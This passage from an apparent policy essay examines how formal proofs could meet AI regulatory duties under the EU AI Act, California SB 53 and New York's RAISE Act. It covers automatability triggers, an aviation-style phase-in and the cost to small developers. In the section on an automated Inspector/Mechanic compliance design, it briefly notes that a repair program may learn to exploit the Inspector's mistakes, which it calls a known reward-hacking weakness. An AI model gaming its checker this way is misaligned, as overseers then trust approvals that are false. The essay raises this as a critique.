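The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy on copyright. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, including with deliberate attacks, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and tampering. The Act doesn't mention formal proof. The voluntary code of practice for these providers comes closest, since its examples of safety measures include techniques that give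 quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. They don't mention formal proof either.

Developers could use proofs in independent audits without any change in the law, though a requirement to undergo an audit doesn't oblige them to supply a proof. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028, and California's 2026 laws also deal with AI auditing. An auditor who received a proof about a developer's access controls could run the proof checker and spend the time saved examining the specification and its assumptions.

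Many legal duties concern what people do, and a proof can't show that they did it. The table sorts some duties from these laws by what a proof could contribute. It includes several duties that the EU Act sets for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that helps decide whom to hire.

| Duty | Could a proof meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Record events automatically (EU) | In full, once someone has listed the events | An engineer can prove that the software writes a record for every event on the list |
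| Let a person stop the system (EU) | In part | A proof can cover the stop function, but not whether the person notices a problem in time |
| Protect the model from theft (EU) | In part | A proof can cover the access-control software, but not a bribed employee or a stolen disk |
| Use representative training data (EU) | In part | A program can check the proportions in a dataset, but people must decide whom it should represent |
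| Attack the model deliberately to find faults (EU) | Not at all | The duty is to carry out tests |
| Report serious incidents (EU, California, New York) | Not at all | Someone has to discover the incident and judge how serious it is |
| Publish a safety plan (California, New York) | Not at all | The duty is to publish a document |

Even where the table entry is "in full", the regulator needs evidence that the software in use is the software that was proved. A legislature that wanted proofs would get more from creating a narrow duty, such as requiring payment agents to have a proved spending gate, than from adding the word "proof" to existing duties.

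Wasil and colleagues would let regulators demand much more, including proofs about a model's architecture and training process. Such a rule would be premature because so few of these proofs exist.

### Regulate early or late?

A strict rule can drive small companies out of a market if it is introduced too early, but it can't undo harm that occurs before it is introduced. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, argue that AI progress will make it easier to decide when to introduce such rules because AI systems will do much of the compliance work. The two lawyers say they disagree about how strictly to regulate AI.

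Suppose a safety rule would cost each company $500,000 a year today, but only $5,000 a year two years from now, once AI agents can do the work. If the legislature acts now, each company pays about $1 million to give the public two more years of protection. If it waits, companies save that money, but an accident may happen in the meantime. The legislature also can't know whether the cost will fall in two years or ten.

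O'Keefe and Frazier therefore propose an "automatability trigger", under which the legislature passes a rule now but the rule takes effect only when compliance has become cheap. Their example is a law against exporting a model's weights without permission if the model would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated tool could identify such models. The tool would have to be available to every company on fair terms, cost at most $10,000 per model and produce clear explanations of its results. It could wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless models and miss at most 1% of dangerous ones.

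Those error rates are less strict than they sound. If companies submit 1,000 models and 10 are dangerous, the tool will probably flag all 10, but it may also flag about 10 of the 990 harmless ones. Half of the flagged models would then be harmless, and someone would have to examine all 20.

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* concedes that a trigger could start a rule too late if dangerous abilities arrive before the tools for compliance. Companies might also have a reason to delay those tools, since the rule would bind some of the developers best placed to build them. But the trigger also creates a reason to build them, because anyone with a tool that works would have customers once the rule takes effect. A legislature could limit the risk of delay by adding a date on which the rule takes effect regardless of cost.

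### Paperwork and proof

O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to automate compliance tasks such as testing models, filing reports, training staff, following changes in the law and writing to regulators. Most of the tasks they list don't involve proof. Automation can't shorten a mandatory wait, such as a six-month delay before a company releases a model's weights.

An AI agent can write a 300-page safety report in minutes, but the regulator still has to find out whether it is true. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that regulators could use AI too, to analyse comments on proposed rules and to answer companies' requests for guidance. If regulators also used AI to check safety reports, one fallible system would be assessing the work of another. If a company submits a proof, the regulator can run a small proof checker instead, but the regulator still has to review the specification and confirm that the proof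 is about the right software.

The difference also affects how a regulator should reward companies that use approved tools. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest inspecting such companies less often, or presuming that they comply unless someone shows otherwise. A company would lose this protection if it gave the tool misleading information. That condition is hard to enforce for a tool that reads documents the company wrote, but easier for a proof about a program, since an inspector can compare the program the proof covers with the one on the company's server.

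In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) propose automating the whole process. They argue that AI systems change too quickly for human experts to keep up, and cite an estimate that complying with the EU Act could account for up to 17% of a system's total cost. In their design, a program called the Inspector examines an AI system's data, code, weights and documents, and reports any breach of the law. A second program, the Mechanic, repairs the breach, for example by removing faulty data and retraining the model. The Inspector then checks the system again. If the two programs get stuck in a loop, the operator may have to pause the AI system.

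This is a research plan, and nobody has built the complete system. Marino and Lane propose testing it on snapshots of real AI systems that human experts have labelled as compliant or not. They acknowledge that experts may disagree about the labels, since the law has grey areas. There is also no reliable way yet to verify information about data and models from outside suppliers.

The Inspector could be a language model, a set of fixed rules or a collection of tests, so its approval would not be a proof. A Mechanic that keeps trying until the Inspector approves may also learn to exploit the Inspector's mistakes, a weakness Tan found when training models to write verified programs. Marino and Lane want repaired systems to return to use without human review, which would make such mistakes more dangerous. A proof checker could serve as the Inspector for duties that someone can specify exactly,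 such as keeping records, and people could still judge the rest.

### How a proof requirement could be phased in

Aviation took about two decades to go from tolerating proofs to having clear rules for them. The 1992 edition of DO-178 mentioned formal methods as an alternative, but manufacturers had to persuade the authorities in each case. According to Joyce, this was apparently not easy for the A380. A committee began work on the rules in 2005 and approved them as a supplement in 2010. The FAA recognised the supplement in *AC 20-115C* (2013).

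A regulator of AI agents could follow the same order, but faster:

1. It accepts proofs as evidence from any company that offers them, and publishes what it learned from each case.
2. It publishes specifications for a few common components, such as spending gates, and inspects companies less often if they use proved versions.
3. It requires proofs for those components where a failure would be serious.

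For the last step, the legislature could borrow the idea of a trigger. For spending gates, it might read:

```
This requirement takes effect six months after the regulator finds that:
(a) it has published a specification for spending gates, and
    outsiders have had a year to look for loopholes in it;
(b) at least two competing tools can each prove 95% of a secret
    collection of correct gates;
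(c) proving one gate costs no more than $1,000; and
(d) two independent checkers accept the proofs.
```

Condition (a) matters most because proofs may become cheap before anyone has written a good specification, and companies would then prove the wrong thing. The trigger doesn't need to limit how many unsafe gates the tools approve, because a sound checker rejects every false proof. The tools may still fail on some correct gates, so companies would need another option, such as buying a standard gate that already has a proof.

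The law would also need transition rules for older systems. The FAA lets manufacturers reuse software approved under earlier editions if its level of assurance is high enough for the new aircraft and it has an acceptable safety record. An AI regulator could similarly let companies keep an existing gate until they next change it. This would be riskier than in aviation, because new AI models may find unnoticed flaws in an old gate.

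### Who would look after the specifications and checkers?

The committee that wrote DO-333 included people from Airbus, Dassault, NASA, the FAA and its European counterpart, as well as companies that sell verification tools. This gave it expertise that a regulator alone would lack, but it also gave manufacturers and toolmakers a say in rules that affect their own costs. A committee writing a similar standard for AI would also need members who have no product to sell.

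Checkers need to be updated much faster than standards. New editions of the Common Criteria came out in 2022 and 2026, whereas Lean's developers released a fix for the Collatz bug on the day they received the report. A law that named one version of Lean would soon require companies to use a checker with known faults. A better law would name a body that keeps a public list of accepted checkers and can remove one within hours.

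That body would also have to store every proof it relies on, so it can recheck them all when someone finds a bug. Rechecking would take computer time but little human work. Changing a specification would take more work, because each company would then need a new proof and perhaps a new gate. The body could publish amendments on fixed dates, with an emergency procedure for loopholes that people are already exploiting.

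This body would have to decide what to accept as evidence that a proof tool is sound, a question Joyce raises about authorities in general. DO-333 requires manufacturers to assess such tools. With Lean, the body could concentrate on the kernels and ignore the AI system that found the proof. For an automated verifier, it would have to assess the solver too, or require the solver to produce a proof that a smaller program can check.

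### The cost to small developers

Many AI laws protect small companies by exempting models trained with less than a set amount of computing power. SB 53, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, that much computing cost roughly $100 million in 2023, so any company that exceeded the threshold could afford lawyers. The threshold is less useful for agents, because a start-up with three employees can build a payment agent on someone else's model, and that agent can lose just as much money as a large bank's.

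In the Vero tests, agents proved whole repositories for about $67 each, though they failed on many. The proof itself may therefore be a minor expense for a small company, but the company would also have to pay someone who can read the specification, connect the proved gate to its systems and update the proof when the software changes. Marino and Lane cite estimates that complying with the EU Act can cost up to €400,000 for some kinds of systems. A proof requirement would add to that cost unless it replaced some of the existing work.

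Shared components could reduce this cost. If a supplier spends $200,000 on a proved spending gate and sells it to 1,000 companies, each company's share is $200. The companies could run the checker themselves, so they wouldn't have to trust the supplier. But a company whose agents handle refunds in an unusual way may not be able to use the standard gate. The regulator should make sure several suppliers compete, since a single supplier of approved gates could set high prices.

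### Forecasts and what happened

People who predict that AI will make proofs or compliance cheap rarely give a year. In September 2025 the law professor Paul Ohm wrote that automation would drive the cost of compliance almost to zero and that the burden would "soon be nothing but a bad memory". O'Keefe and Frazier also expect costs to fall, but not as far. The table compares Ohm's prediction and several older expectations with the situation in December 2026.

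| Made in | Expectation | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Joyce: the aviation supplement will very likely serve as a model for other fields | The EU, California and New York laws discussed above had not adopted anything like it |
| 2023 | Tegmark and Omohundro: machine learning will make proofs easy to produce | Largely true in mathematics and for many small programs |
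| 2024 | Dickson: AI will help with proofs, but not enough with specifications and models of the world | True so far, although AI can write some acceptable specifications |
| 2024 | Buzzard's project: a first phase, funded until 2029, will reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results known in the 1980s | AI agents had proved the whole theorem in Lean |
| 2025 | Ohm: compliance will soon cost almost nothing | Too early to judge |

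Optimists about proof-writing have predicted well, and progress surprised even Dalrymple. The sceptics' best predictions were about the work around the proof, especially the specification and the model of the world. The record gives no good reason to expect that work to become routine as soon as proof-writing does.

Institutions have been even slower. The FAA recognised DO-333 eight years after the committee first met, even though Airbus already had working examples. A legislature could act faster after a serious accident, but it would have to use whatever specifications already existed. Regulators could start writing and testing specifications for gates now, without waiting for better provers. ARIA's projects on production software, due to end in late 2027, should provide better evidence of how much work it takes to keep such proofs up to date.
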